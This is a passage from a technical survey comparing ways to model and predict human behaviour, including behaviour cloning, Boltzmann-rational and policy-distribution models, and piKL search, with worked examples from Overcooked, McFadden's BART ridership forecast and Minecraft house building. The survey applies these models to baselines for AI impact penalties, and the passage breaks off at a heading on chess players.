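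These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person wasn't trying to cook and mainly watched the AI or got in its way. The researchers think these users, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see where it would break. When the excluded games are included, the advantage over population-based training remains significant, but the advantage over self-play is not quite significant (p = .06).

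Excluding them is defensible if the question is which agent cooks best with a willing partner, and similar numbers were removed for each agent (15, 11 and 15). It is harder to defend if the goal is to forecast what people do, because people teased the robot in a large share of these games, and the data used to train a clone on two people cooking together probably contained no examples of this.

### Where the clone fell short

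The clone was a very poor human model in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which may be the layouts where a good model was most needed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agent trained with the clone there still had wrong expectations about people.

The clone also couldn't adapt to its partner, because it reads only the current state and has no memory of the game so far. Real people learned their partner's quirks within a few minutes. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents kept trying to take one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The researchers guess that the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation because people made up for some of the self-play agents' faults, which the proxy human couldn't do.

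The chefs could still get stuck when the clone's randomness was removed. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with a planner that searched for the best sequence of actions. To keep the search manageable, they made the clones always take their most likely action. The two clones modeled the same group of people, but a small difference between them was enough to cause problems when the planner relied on one and played with the other. The two chefs often fell into loops that lasted the rest of the game, and they earned little or nothing.

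*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared the original human recordings from three layouts with games the published clones played on the same layouts. For each game, it measured a player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered. People divided the work in many ways, from nearly all the cooking to nearly all the delivering, while the clones' games covered only a narrow part of that range. The simulated office days described earlier were also too much alike. A baseline computed from such rollouts may be right on average but understate how much people vary, so an unusual but human division of labor would look like something the AI had caused.

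Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the assumption that people want what the game rewards. In a layout they designed, either onion soup or tomato soup earns points, but the tomatoes are far away. Self-play agents learn to make only onion soup. If a person who prefers tomatoes starts a tomato soup, the agent adds an onion, which makes the soup worth nothing.

Their remedy is to train partners that each pursue a randomly chosen hidden reward, such as points for handling tomatoes, and then train an agent to cooperate with all of them. With a scripted partner that only placed tomatoes, this agent scored 278 on average, against 16 to 23 for three other methods. In a study with 60 volunteers, people clearly preferred the new agent during free play. When asked to score as high as possible, they did about equally well with every agent in two of the three original layouts, and better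 with the new agent in the third, Counter Circuit.

The paper also proves that for any fixed human policy, there is some hidden reward that accounts for it. This makes the approach very flexible, but assuming a hidden reward doesn't by itself rule out any fixed policy. Predicting a particular person's behavior still requires finding out which reward they have.

### Why self-play fails with new partners

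In their 2019 paper, Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The clone-trained agent might have done well only because the clone's erratic play exposed it to more varied situations, not because the clone resembled people. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also have made agents more robust but hadn't helped. However, they acknowledged that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance.

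Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI partners in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten self-play agents separately and then paired them with one another. They also trained ten more whose practice games began from states collected while different agents played together. These agents still practiced only with copies of themselves, so they could not learn another agent's habits.

| Layout | Self-play, with its own copy | Self-play, with a stranger | Self-play from varied states, with a stranger |
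| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

So most of the loss with a stranger came from unfamiliar states. The strangers were other AI agents, and the study doesn't show that people would cause the same loss. But it weakens the argument for human models that relies on game scores, because an agent can cooperate well with someone it predicts badly if it can act well in whatever state they reach. An impact penalty, however, needs the prediction itself. The study also doesn't affect the direct evidence from the next-action tests that self-play mispredicts people.

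Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination and built a harder one, OvercookedV2, in which an agent has to work out what its partner means. Each chef sees only nearby tiles, the required recipe changes, and in some layouts only one chef can see it. Self-play agents invent private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on a certain counter. In one layout they scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with unfamiliar partners, since a wrong delivery loses points. Practice from varied states raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17.

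### Recent work on predicting players

The 2019 clones are now mainly a historical benchmark, though researchers still use the proxy human as a convenient test partner. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) used the old recordings to build a better clone. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes in short phrases what sets each player's behavior apart in clips of the games. A smaller network learns to produce a numerical code for such phrases from the last few moments of play, and the clone chooses its actions partly based on that code. The code represents what a player has in mind, so two cloned players in the same state can act differently.

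This clone scored 152 with a proxy human in Cramped Room, and a clone with the same type of network but no inner speech scored 116. In Asymmetric Advantages the scores were 228 and 216. A clone that scores higher isn't necessarily more like a person, and the proxy human in this game was itself a clone.

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent can predict people. Their agent trains with a varied group of AI partners in many generated kitchens. It also has to predict the game's next state from the game's history and the agent's own next action, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than five other methods and predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had never trained on human data. Better players were easier to predict. The agent's estimate of a person's skill also loosely matched how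 much experience they reported.

Beating chance is easy here, because one of the five options is "stay", and always guessing it would have been right more than half the time in the 2019 recordings. Zhang and colleagues also note that their agent picks up a partner's general skill level more than what that partner is about to do.

Predicting a partner's behavior can still help in play. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into a tree of readable rules and tests it with real people on five layouts. The full version predicts what the partner will do and acts accordingly. For instance, when a soup is ready, it can predict that the person will deliver it, and so start on the next pot itself. This version had the highest average score on every layout, and a version without prediction had the lowest. The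 comparison doesn't measure how often the predictions were right.

Language models also play the game themselves, usually in modified forms. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for vision-language models, uses a 50-step version. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), two language models work in separate kitchens, one has the recipe, and they can pass things only across a counter. *NestRL* (2026) gives a language model a text drawing of the kitchen and a summary of earlier games with the same partner, and asks it to state what the partner intends before it plans. Because the partners in these set-ups are artificial too, they test how language models cooperate with other programs more than how well they forecast people.

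Two other papers recorded new games with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested its agents with proxy humans and real people, and counted the collisions between the two chefs per soup delivered in the games with real people. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) recorded people playing with each other and with an AI. Pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. People paired with the AI tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the AI, without any visible effect on the total score. A penalty that counted only soups would therefore miss this shift. To measure it, the human model would have to predict how the same person divides the work with a different partner.

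## Boltzmann-rational models: rail commuters and kitchen players

Behavior cloning can't model people in a situation that nobody has recorded, such as a kitchen with a new partner or a railway that hasn't opened. A Boltzmann-rational model can still forecast what people will do there, because it starts from a reward function instead of recordings. In the 1970s an economist used a model of this kind to forecast the ridership of a new railway and came very close. Decades later, such a model did no better than chance at predicting Overcooked players.

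### Three routes to work

Suppose a commuter can take route A in 22 minutes, route B in 20 or route C in 25, and cares only about time. The value v of a route is then minus its length in minutes. The model gives route i the probability

P(i) = exp(β · vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · vⱼ)

Researchers call β, which also appeared in the recommender study, the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 each route has a probability of one third, and as β grows the probability of route B approaches 1. If β = 0.5 per minute and route B has a weight of 1, route A has a weight of exp(−0.5 · 2) = 0.37 and route C has a weight of exp(−0.5 · 5) = 0.08. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.45, gives probabilities of about 25% for A, 69% for B and 6% for C.

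β has a unit, so 0.5 per minute is the same as 30 per hour. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the reward, so a β means nothing until somebody fixes that scale. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates from behavioral experiments of between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. If the worst route counts as 0 and the best as 1, our commuter has a β of 2.5. A β of 4 would give route B 82%, and a β of 16 would give it 99.8%, so the published range covers people who often take a slower route and people who almost never do.

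The rule goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who assumed in 1959 that the relative preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Pitis shows how a version of this assumption leads to the exponential. Suppose the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference d between the two values, through some function ψ(d). The ratio of A to C equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, while the differences in value add up. So

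ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂)

If better options are always more likely to be chosen, the only solution is ψ(d) = exp(β · d) with a positive β. In the example, route A is 0.37 times as likely to be chosen as route B, whether or not route C is open. Pitis offers the argument as a guide to designing artificial agents, so it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

People clearly don't choose this way when some of the options are near-duplicates. Suppose the designer lists the two sides of the street on route B as separate 20-minute routes. The rule now gives that street a total probability of 82%, and route A drops from 25% to 15%, although nothing about the commute has changed. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. A standard remedy, the *nested logit* model, groups similar options so that they compete mainly with one another. The same problem would affect an impact penalty for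 the kitchen robot, because listing three kinds of toast instead of one would make fried eggs less likely in the baseline.

### A railway that hadn't opened

In the early 1970s the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, was under construction around San Francisco. Planners mostly used *gravity models*, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. The economist Daniel McFadden thought these models were too coarse. They discarded details such as whether someone had a car available, and they were of little use for predicting the effects of a new railway.

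In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) describes his 1971 proposal to model each traveler's choice instead. He assumed that people follow their own interests but have different tastes, so some drive and others take the bus even when they face the same costs and travel times. If the unobserved part of each person's taste follows a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the share of people choosing each option follows the exponential rule above.

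His team surveyed travelers in 1972 and, on a larger scale, in 1973. They used data on individual trips, including details such as the waiting time and the number of blocks to a bus stop, to model how people chose among the ways of traveling they already had. BART could then enter the model as one more option with its own costs and times. In 1975, with the trains running, the team interviewed the same people again. These are the shares of journeys to work:

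| Way of traveling | Actual | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast had been about 15%, more than twice the actual share. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that total ridership in 1975 was also about half of BART's initial forecast, 131,400 riders instead of 258,500. But the official forecast was easy to improve on, since McFadden describes it as based very loosely on gravity calculations, with some boosterism added. The closeness of his own forecast to the actual share is therefore more impressive than its margin over the official one.

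That closeness was partly luck. The forecast for BART was off by only 0.1 percentage points, but those for driving alone and for buses were off by 4.1 and 2.7. McFadden writes that his team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running. The first error would have raised the BART forecast and the second would have lowered it, so they probably offset each other.

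Luce's assumption may have contributed to the error on buses. It implies that, for any one traveler, a new option reduces the probability of every existing option by the same fraction. Trains are more like buses than like cars, so BART probably attracted more bus riders than the assumption allows. That would leave fewer people on buses and more in cars than predicted, as in the table, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

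Errors that cancel in one forecast may not cancel in another. If the forecast had been of how many riders BART would lose without buses to its stations, the model would have predicted too small a loss, because it would have assumed that many of those riders would walk to the station instead. An impact penalty depends on differences like the one between ridership with and without the buses.

### From one choice to a whole game

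A commuter makes one choice a morning, but an Overcooked player makes about 1,200 in a recorded game. To cover the whole game, the model applies the same rule to trajectories. The probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ))

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s. With six actions per step there are far too many trajectories to list. But if each action leads to a known next state s′, the same distribution comes from a rule for single steps:

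π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σₐ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q is the value of taking an action and then carrying on, and V is the value of being in a state. A program sets V to zero at the end of the game and works backward. (General versions average over chance events and give later rewards less weight.)

V is a little higher than the value of the best action. For our commuter at the front door it is −19.3, although the fastest route takes 20 minutes. The extra 0.7 comes from the other routes, which also have some probability. As a result, the model predicts that people will tend toward places with many tolerable onward routes. This is the problem of the two sides of the street on a larger scale.

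### Why four days on route A change nothing

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan use a commuter like ours to explain why the standard model failed in all three Overcooked layouts they tested. Suppose the commuter takes route A on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The model's probability for a week of trips is

P(week) ∝ exp(−β · (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅)) = exp(−β · t₁) · … · exp(−β · t₅)

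where t₁ to t₅ are the five travel times. Because this is a product with one factor per day, the first four days cancel out of the forecast for Friday, which stays at 25% for route A and 69% for route B. The model gave only a 0.4% chance to four days in a row on route A, but when that happens, the forecast for Friday is still the same.

In a game, the Boltzmann model's forecast depends only on the current state, so the model assumes that a person's departures from the best plan are independent of one another. Real departures tend to repeat, because people have habits and lasting misunderstandings. Laidlaw and Dragan show examples from all three layouts in which a player reaches the same state several times in a game and makes the same poor move each time, while the model keeps predicting a different one.

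The model may have the wrong reward, since the commuter may just like route A. Updating the reward after each trip would improve the forecast, but Laidlaw and Dragan assume that the reward is known, which is reasonable in a game that awards points for soup. They also note that a reward function flexible enough to fit anything is equivalent to imitation, and so loses the advantage of needing little data.

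The many "stay" actions described earlier contributed to the bad score, as did independence and the choice of β. Laidlaw and Dragan didn't fit β to the players but set it to 10, the most random setting at which the model still earned a reasonable score in the game. At β = 0 the model guesses evenly among the six actions, so a β fitted to the recordings couldn't have had a worse cross-entropy on them than even guessing. The finding of "no better than chance" is therefore partly a result of setting β to 10. Still, no fixed β would let the model learn a player's habits.

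### Giving probabilities to policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential rule to policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. They call this the *Boltzmann policy distribution*. It assumes that each person has one policy and keeps it, and that better policies are more common. Bayes' rule then updates the distribution after every action:

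P(π | actions so far) ∝ P(π) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ | sₜ)

The forecast for the next action is the average of what the policies predict, weighted by these updated probabilities.

To continue the example, suppose there are only three possible policies. Each has a favorite route, which the commuter takes on 90% of days, and each of the other two routes gets 5%. The average trip is then 22.05 minutes for someone who favors A, 20.35 for B and 24.6 for C. With J as minus the average trip and β = 0.5, the starting probabilities of the three policies are 28%, 65% and 8%, after rounding. The commuter then takes route A every day:

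| Forecast | Route A | Route B | Route C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory model, any day | 25% | 69% | 6% |
| Policy distribution, day 1 | 28% | 60% | 12% |
| Policy distribution, day 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Policy distribution, day 5 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Someone who favors route A is 18 times as likely to take it as someone who favors route B (0.9 against 0.05). Four days of trips on A multiply the odds that a commuter favors A rather than B by 18⁴, or about 105,000, so by Friday the starting probabilities hardly matter.

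The update can also go wrong if the commuter took route A because of roadworks on route B that ended on Thursday, or because a navigation app recommended it. The second case is serious if the app is the AI system whose impact we want to measure, because we would mistake the app's influence for the commuter's own habit. The baseline without the app would then also have the commuter on route A, and the penalty would be near zero. To avoid this, the designer could include the app's advice in the state, so that a policy can respond to it, or update only on days when the app was off.

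Three policies are enough for this example, but in Overcooked a policy consists of six action probabilities for every possible state of the kitchen. So the researchers trained a neural network that takes the state and a list of 1,000 random numbers and returns the six probabilities. Each list produces one policy. Training favored policies that earned points, but also variety, which a second network estimated by learning to tell the first network's policies from random ones. The setup also gave more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

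The researchers then drew 50,000 policies, had each play the game, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from the game so far. The transformer approximates the Bayesian update without computing it. None of this training used recordings of people.

The policy distribution predicted real players' actions almost as well as a clone did in all three layouts. The clone had trained on recordings of other people in the same layouts, while the policy distribution had only the current game, which lasted about three minutes. When "stay" actions were left out, the policy distribution's cross-entropy was still similar to the clone's, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

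In a control experiment that helps explain this success, the researchers repeated the procedure with random policies and no reward. At first the results looked about as good as the clone's, mostly because the model soon learned to predict "stay". When they removed those actions, it predicted poorly. So adaptation alone produced much of the overall score, but predicting what people did when they moved also required information about what they wanted.

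They also trained AI chefs to cooperate with each human model and paired them with a clone standing in for a person. Chefs trained with the policy distribution scored consistently higher than those trained with the standard Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, giving them a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference.

The test with real players covered only next-action prediction, not rollouts. The method also needs a simulator, a known reward and people who play reasonably well. Overcooked meets these conditions better than a real kitchen, where the resident might want a quick supper, a healthy one or some time alone.

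### Why group shares are easier than one person's steps

Two hypothetical towns each have 1,000 commuters and the same three routes. In the first town, every commuter makes a new random choice each morning, with a 25% chance of taking route A, 69% of taking B and 6% of taking C. In the second, about 250 people always take A, 690 always take B and 60 always take C. Traffic counts look almost the same in both towns, and the exponential rule fits both.

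McFadden's derivation works for the second town, because differences in taste are enough to produce the shares even if nobody acts at random. He needed to forecast only the number of people on the trains, so it didn't matter which kind of town San Francisco was. It does matter for predicting what one commuter will do on Friday. For someone who took route A on the previous four days, the chance of taking it again is 25% in the first town and 100% in the second.

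Some group totals depend on this too. In the first town, about 770 people take route A at least once in a five-day week, compared with 250 in the second. If an AI system closed route A for a week, a penalty based on the number of people affected would be about three times as large in the first town. So a model that gets the daily shares right can still get the baseline badly wrong.

Averaging over many people cancels out independent errors but not errors that everyone shares, such as the mistake about walking to stations. McFadden suggests another reason why forecasts of averages are often roughly right, which is that even people who misjudge times and costs learn simple rules that keep them from acting too far against their own interests. Such a rule might lead to a sensible choice of transport without matching the model at any step.

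The two tests also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how much harder individuals are to predict. McFadden fitted his model to travelers' own choices, while the Overcooked model used a β chosen from game scores. McFadden also had to predict only one choice among four options, rather than a long sequence of key presses.

### Estimating and varying beta

Since people differ, one improvement is to give each person their own β. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, do this for players of educational games. Their program learns one set of action values for everybody and a β for each player, and it fixes the overall scale of the values to separate them from β. In simulated games of peg solitaire, where the true β was known, it recovered each player's β more accurately and much faster than an earlier method. In logs from Aqualab, a science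 game, players with a higher β collected more reward, completed more tasks and worked more efficiently.

This assumes that everyone has the same goal and understands the task the same way. Xu and Ji acknowledge that in the older model they build on, β can also reflect differences in goals or strategy. The people who teased the robot in the Overcooked study might get a low β, as though they were bad at cooking.

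A baseline also needs a β that still holds when the situation changes. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) tested this with two economic games. In the Dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the split. In the Ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then both get nothing. The study estimated how rationality varied among the players of each game and used each estimate to predict offers in the other. It reports good agreement, though for the distribution of offers across a group, not individual players' offers.

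A person's β may also vary from one situation to the next. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function β(s), which could represent a cook who is reliable at the counter and confused at the stove. With data from only one person, a varying β can't be distinguished from a reward that varies in the same way, so the method needs data from several people who share a goal. Lerner planned to test it on the Overcooked recordings but did not run those experiments.

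Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, update β while a person is walking. Their robot doesn't know β or the person's destination g, so it keeps a probability b for each combination. After each observed movement u from position z, it computes

b_new(β, g) ∝ π(u | z; β, g) · b_old(β, g)

If somebody stops to check their phone, low values of β gain probability and the forecast spreads out, so the robot can leave more room. In a trial, a robot moved around a 9.6-by-5.4-meter room with up to five people. There were some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behavior. People often changed course in response to the robot, which complicated the predictions. The researchers measured how quickly the program made its forecasts,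 but not how well the forecasts matched where people went.

Spreading out the forecast makes sense for avoiding collisions, but it wouldn't solve the commuter problem. Suppose β could be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5 per minute, each equally likely at first. The first forecast is 21% for route A, 68% for B and 10% for C. After the commuter takes route A for four days, most of the probability moves to β = 0.1, which represents erratic choices, even though the commuter is very regular. The forecast becomes 32%, 48% and 20%. Route B is still the most likely, and the probability of route C, which the commuter has never taken, has doubled.

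The same limit affects choices that most people get wrong. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If the reward is for being right, the model gives the wrong answer a 50% probability at β = 0 and less at any higher β, so it can't predict that most people will make this mistake.

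Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use this example to argue against a constant β when training language models on human judgments. They have another language model estimate the probability D that a recorded judgment reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. Suspect judgments then have little influence on training. In experiments with simulated labels that favored the biased answer three times out of four, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way.

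Horter and colleagues want to recover what people would prefer if they weren't biased. But a baseline forecast has to include the bias, because the bias would have affected what people did without the AI. Lowering β makes the forecast less confident without moving it toward the mistake people actually make.

Learning causes a similar difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the Boltzmann rule isn't itself a model of learning. The paper models someone who applies the rule to their current estimate of the rewards, and accounts for improvement by assuming that this estimate approaches the truth over time. Forecasting Overcooked players who get better from game to game would need a similar assumption.

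A more direct way to represent habits is to change what a person does when they don't deliberate. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a person starts from a default policy q and departs from it only when the gain is worth the mental effort. They choose the probabilities p that maximize

Σₐ p(a) · U(a) − (1/κ) · Σₐ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

where U is the value of an action and the second sum measures how far p is from q. The solution is

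p(a) ∝ q(a) · exp(κ · U(a))

κ works like β, except that at κ = 0 the person follows their default instead of choosing at random. If our commuter's default is route A on 90% of days and each of the others on 5%, then κ = 0.5 gives 86% for A, 13% for B and 1% for C. The model can now predict a habit and still predict a shift toward route B if it suddenly gets much faster.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a related model in which a person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise follows a Boltzmann policy with their own β. Both proposals require the designer to know the person's default behavior. The second paper suggests that this default could reflect social norms, but the designer couldn't learn from those norms that this commuter takes route A. Someone would have to observe the commuter, preferably before the AI system starts giving directions.

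## Minecraft house building: eight human models compared

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of models of how people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Some cloned people's default behavior from recordings, some were driven only by reward, and some followed a clone except where another action would serve the person's goal much better. The paper scored each model on how well it predicted people's next actions and also had it build whole houses. The model that best predicted next actions built far too slowly.

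### The task and the recordings

The builder works in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step the builder can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block means choosing a cell and a type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions. Only a small share is valid at any moment, because the builder can't break air or reach across the whole grid.

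The goal is to build a particular house, which the builder sees as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The builder earns a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

The researchers recorded 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half the games the person built alone. In the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could watch each other build but had no other way to communicate.

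### The eight models

Two of the models learned to build houses alone through reinforcement learning, without human data. One uses PPO, a common training algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other uses AlphaZero, the method used to master chess and Go through self-play and search.

Three are clones, one trained on the nine solo games, one on the nine games with a helper and one on all 18. Unlike the Overcooked clones, they have a memory of the game so far, and they take the person's previous action as an input. To get more out of so few recordings, the researchers randomly swapped block types in both the house and the blueprint during training.

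Each of the last three models combines one of the clones with a search for actions that earn reward. They use *piKL*, a method Jacob, Wu and colleagues developed for board games (*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, 2021).

### How piKL chooses an action

Let τ(a | s) be the probability that the clone gives to action a in state s. Before each move, the program simulates many possible continuations of the game. At every state it passes through, it tries the action with the highest value of

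Q(s, a) + c · τ(a | s) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s, a) is the number of times it has already tried action a in that state, Q(s, a) is the average reward that followed, and c is the weight on the clone. The procedure is:

1. Start from the current state and keep choosing actions by this formula. Early on, the clone's favorites get most of the attention.
2. On reaching a new state, stop and get the clone's probabilities for the actions available there.
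3. Use the rewards collected along the way to update Q and N for every state on the path.
4. After the last simulation, choose a real action, favoring those that the search tried most often.

Jacob and colleagues explain that this approximately maximizes

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σₐ τ(a) · ln(τ(a) / π(a))

where π is the combined model's policy. The second sum, a *KL divergence*, measures how far π is from the clone. For a fixed number of simulations, λ grows with c. The solution is

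π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the clone gives a 20% chance that the builder places the next block of a wall and an 80% chance that they pause, and placing the block is worth one point more than pausing. The combined model places the block 26% of the time with λ = 3, 45% with λ = 1, and 78% with λ = 0.3.

Jacob and colleagues also use a version that measures the divergence in the other direction. Its solution is π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ), which is the habit rule from the end of the previous section with a clone as the default. If the clone gives every action the same probability, the solution becomes the Boltzmann rule.

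The search assigns zero probability to actions it never tried, which can make the cross-entropy infinite, as in Overcooked. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities by approximating the result of an endless search, which gives every valid action a nonzero probability.

### Next actions and whole houses

The table gives each model's cross-entropy on people's actions and the share of the house it finished when building alone. The clones and piKL models were scored by cross-validation, so they were tested on games they had not trained on.

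| Model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Effective number of choices | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.23 | 205,000 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 940 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 8.2 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, games with helper | 2.13 | 8.4 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
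| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 6.6 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 8.8 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, games with helper | 2.25 | 9.5 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 7.2 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The effective number of choices is the exponential of the cross-entropy for people building alone. An even guess among n actions has a cross-entropy of ln n, so the best clone's cross-entropy was about that of an even guess among six or seven actions. An even guess among 20,000 would score 9.9. PPO scored worse than that because it assigned almost no probability to many actions people took.

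However, comparing the models with a uniform guess among 20,000 actions makes them look better than they are, because most of those actions are invalid and the models can rule them out. If a builder typically had 200 valid actions, guessing uniformly among them would score 5.3, which is better than AlphaZero but still much worse than the clones.

The clone trained on all the games predicted next actions best, but after ten minutes it had finished only 41% of the house, compared with 80% for people. The matching piKL model finished 75% but predicted slightly worse. Its cross-entropy was 0.09 higher, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actions was about 9% lower.

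After ten minutes, even the two reward-driven models, PPO and AlphaZero, were closer to people than any clone was. But the best clone was closer after three minutes, when people had finished 25% of the house, the best clone 9%, and the reward-driven models about 80%. Comparing progress only near the end would hide how much the reward-driven models rushed, because progress can't go above 100%.

These differences would matter a lot for an impact penalty. Suppose a person with an AI helper has finished 95% of a house after ten minutes. The helper added 15 percentage points compared with people building alone. It would seem to have added 54 points if the baseline were the best clone and 20 if it were piKL. If the baseline were AlphaZero, the helper would seem to have slowed the person down.

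### Why a little search changes so much

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the clones' slow progress to compounding errors. Search counteracts these errors because it keeps favoring actions that bring the house closer to the blueprint, even after the clone has reached a state that isn't in the recordings.

It doesn't take much search to have this effect. The researchers tried three values of c, with a higher value keeping the model closer to the clone:

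| Model, trained on all games | Cross-entropy, person alone | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| piKL, c = 10 | 2.28 | 39% | 82% |
| piKL, c = 30 | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| piKL, c = 50 | 1.91 | 21% | 65% |
| Clone alone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% |

At c = 50, the model's cross-entropy is only 0.02 higher than the clone's, but the model finishes 24 percentage points more of the house in ten minutes.

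The researchers chose c = 30 partly because it matched people's speed, so the close match in the main comparison isn't an independent test. Still, one setting came within five points of people's progress at all four measured times, which adjusting a single number doesn't guarantee. The test also covers only speed, so a model could finish the same share of the house as people while building the roof, walls and floor in an order no person would choose.

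Changing the clones' inputs had a similar effect. Removing the person's previous action raised the cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.40, but the clone then built slightly faster over the first ten minutes, which a designer who chose inputs by cross-entropy alone would miss. This may be because people often repeat an action, such as walking, so the previous action helps predict the next one. In a rollout, though, the previous action is the clone's own, and a clone that relies on it may keep walking for too long.

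### People alone and people with a helper

Training on recordings of people building alone gave the worst rollouts in this study, even though such recordings seem like the natural training data for an inaction baseline. The clone trained on solo games finished 30% of the house in ten minutes, while the one trained on games with a helper finished 40%. On next actions by people building alone, the solo clone's cross-entropy was only 0.02 lower.

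These results don't establish that recordings with a helper are better, because each clone learned from only nine games and the researchers trained the two for different lengths of time. The evidence is clearer that using all 18 games improved next-action prediction in both situations. With so few recordings, doubling their number helped more than matching the situation exactly.

The piKL models did worse at predicting people who had a helper. For the versions trained on all games, adding search raised the cross-entropy by 0.09 when the person was alone and by 0.21 when they had help. A likely reason is that the search assumes the other player does nothing, so it may predict that the person will build a wall that the helper is already building. That assumption is fine for a baseline in which the AI stays idle, but a stepwise penalty also needs a rollout of what happens after the AI acts.

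Laidlaw and colleagues built these models mainly to train AI helpers. Helpers trained with piKL models worked best across the different simulated builders, and those trained with the reward-driven models worked worst. In a test with 16 people, participants needed significantly fewer building actions with one of the piKL-trained helpers than when alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human. As in Overcooked, though, a good helper is only indirect evidence that the human model used to train it predicts people well.

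Five people are too few to show how much builders vary, and they all did the same kind of task. The largest limitation is that the models were given the goal. piKL could search for useful actions because it had the blueprint and a score for every block. The kitchen robot would first have to work out what the resident wants for supper, and if it guessed wrong, search would lead it to confidently forecast the wrong meal.

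### Chess players who calculate

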